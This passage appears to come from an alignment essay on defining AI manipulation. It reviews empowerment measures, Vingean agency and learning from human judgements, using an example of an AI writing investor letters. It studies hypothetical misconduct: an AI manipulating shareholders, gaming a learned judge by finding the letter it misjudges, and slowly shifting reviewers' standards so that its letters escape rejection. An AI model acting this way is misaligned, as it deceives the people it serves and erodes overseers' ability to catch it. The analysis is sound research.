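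Another difficulty is that a chef's goal of baking a cake is only instrumental. If the restaurant needs soup, the head chef can change that goal without wronging anyone. The shareholders' concern for the climate isn't a step in a larger plan they share with the AI, so the rule would have to protect a kind of goal that the parts don't have. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* adds that people expect to solve one part of a plan without much changing the rest. This expectation holds for fetching cocoa powder, but the honest emissions report is valuable to the shareholders because it changes their whole plan.

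### Power and surprise as substitutes

Perhaps a definition of something nearby would do instead. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposes that a safe AI needn't learn people's values in detail if it tries to increase their empowerment, meaning their control over the future. Researchers measure this as the most information a person's actions, *A*, could carry into a later state of the world, *S*:

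*E* = max I(*A*; *S*),

where the maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions. If every action has a certain result, *E* is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about. Shareholders who can expand the company, clean it up, sell it or close it have 2 bits.

Cannell describes an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an artificial assistant increased a leader's options in a simple grid world. The assistant opened doors and got out of the way without knowing what the leader wanted. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the leader from entering a tunnel with few exits, even though the tunnel led to a large reward.

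Empowerment is a poor test for manipulation because it counts what people could do, whether or not they would do it. If the mocking letters ensure that the shareholders always choose expansion, the shareholders still have 2 bits of empowerment, since they could vote for any of the other three options. Cannell recognises a general form of this problem. You could type a string of characters right now that would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but you have no way of working it out, so a sensible measure should count only actions a person might really take. If we count only the votes the shareholders would really cast, the letters reduce them to 0 bits, but so does an honest report that makes them certain to choose a clean-up.

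Byrnes read Cannell as hoping that an AI would learn what it means not to be manipulated itself and then apply that to people. Cannell replies in the comments that this isn't quite right, because empowerment isn't the absence of manipulation. An AI that maximised people's empowerment might best increase their long-term potential by manipulating them. Cannell says any alignment method will face this trade-off, as parents do.

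Demski's notion of Vingean agency starts from unpredictability, like the intuition Byrnes describes, and tries to make the idea rigorous. Something is an agent to an observer who can predict what it will achieve better than how it will achieve it. *Relative Abstracted Agency* gives the example of an amateur who can predict the result of a game against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen but little about his moves.

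The Vingean definition identifies agents quite well, but it doesn't protect their goals. Byrnes points out that if an AI brainwashed you into wanting paperclips, and you then came up with a brilliant plan to make them, you would still be a Vingean agent. Demski also accepts that an observer who could work everything out would see no agents in this sense, which is close to what Byrnes fears about very capable AI. Demski's answer to the brainwashing problem is the idea of legitimacy, covered earlier.

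### Learning the line from people's judgements

An AI could also learn what people consider manipulative from examples, without a definition. One commenter on Byrnes's post agrees that there is no sharp line and that the problem can't be solved in the limit, but thinks people can use judgement to draw the line well enough to get a future they like a lot. Another stresses that some cases are clear, however we classify the rest.

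This approach is easier with language models. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that systems trained first on vast amounts of human writing have to understand concepts like honesty early. It adds that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it, but that early understanding makes the concept more likely to shape what the system wants. If an evaluator showed such a model thousands of investor letters with people's verdicts, the model would probably learn to flag the mocking ones even if nobody could state the rule.

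That would be a real achievement, and it covers much of what evaluators need today. But it may fail under stronger optimisation, for the same reason that Demski wouldn't train an AI to maximise endorsement. A learned judge that is right about 99 letters in 100 can still be completely wrong about the other one, so the 2ε guarantee doesn't apply. An AI that searches for the most persuasive letter the judge will approve may well find the one it misjudges. Clear cases also help less here, because an AI optimised to persuade will move towards unclear ones.

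Byrnes regards learning from judgement as giving up on a True Name and trying something else. The main worry is that the judgements can change. Byrnes imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with pleasure and to follow society's norms. It might never break a norm, but it could gradually shift the norms, perhaps without intending to, until they allowed what it wanted.

Suppose reviewers score the ridicule in each month's investor letter from 0 to 100, and reject any letter that scores more than 5 points above the one before. If they start from a letter that scores 0, the AI's letters can reach 60 in a year without a rejection. In January, the same reviewers would have rejected the December letter. The developer could hold the AI to the January standard permanently, but that would lock in any mistakes in that standard.

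Having people judge the whole path might work better. Before the AI starts, reviewers would see a forecast of all twelve letters and of how their own standards would change. One commenter suggests that an AI could evaluate its plans this way, looking at how a future unfolds and not only at what people in that future would say. Byrnes finds the idea plausible. The part of the AI that cares about norms might notice that it was steadily changing people's standards, see that as bad and stop, or it might not notice. The commenter adds that planning one step at a time takes far less computation than imagining whole futures, and that an AI could examine its other goals in fine detail while checking for manipulation only roughly.

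The worry is greatest for an AI with strong goals about the distant future. Byrnes thinks some such goals are necessary, because people who solve very hard problems usually care directly about the result. An AI without such goals would have less reason to change anyone's standards, although standards could still drift as people and models learned from each other. Byrnes doesn't claim to know how serious the problem is, and says that learning from people's judgement might be fine.

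Byrnes also considers making the AI bad at manipulation, like a brilliant engineer with no social skills, so that it would matter less whether the AI wanted to manipulate people. But Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable system to learn how eventually. Until then, it would probably also struggle to explain the emissions figures to confused shareholders.
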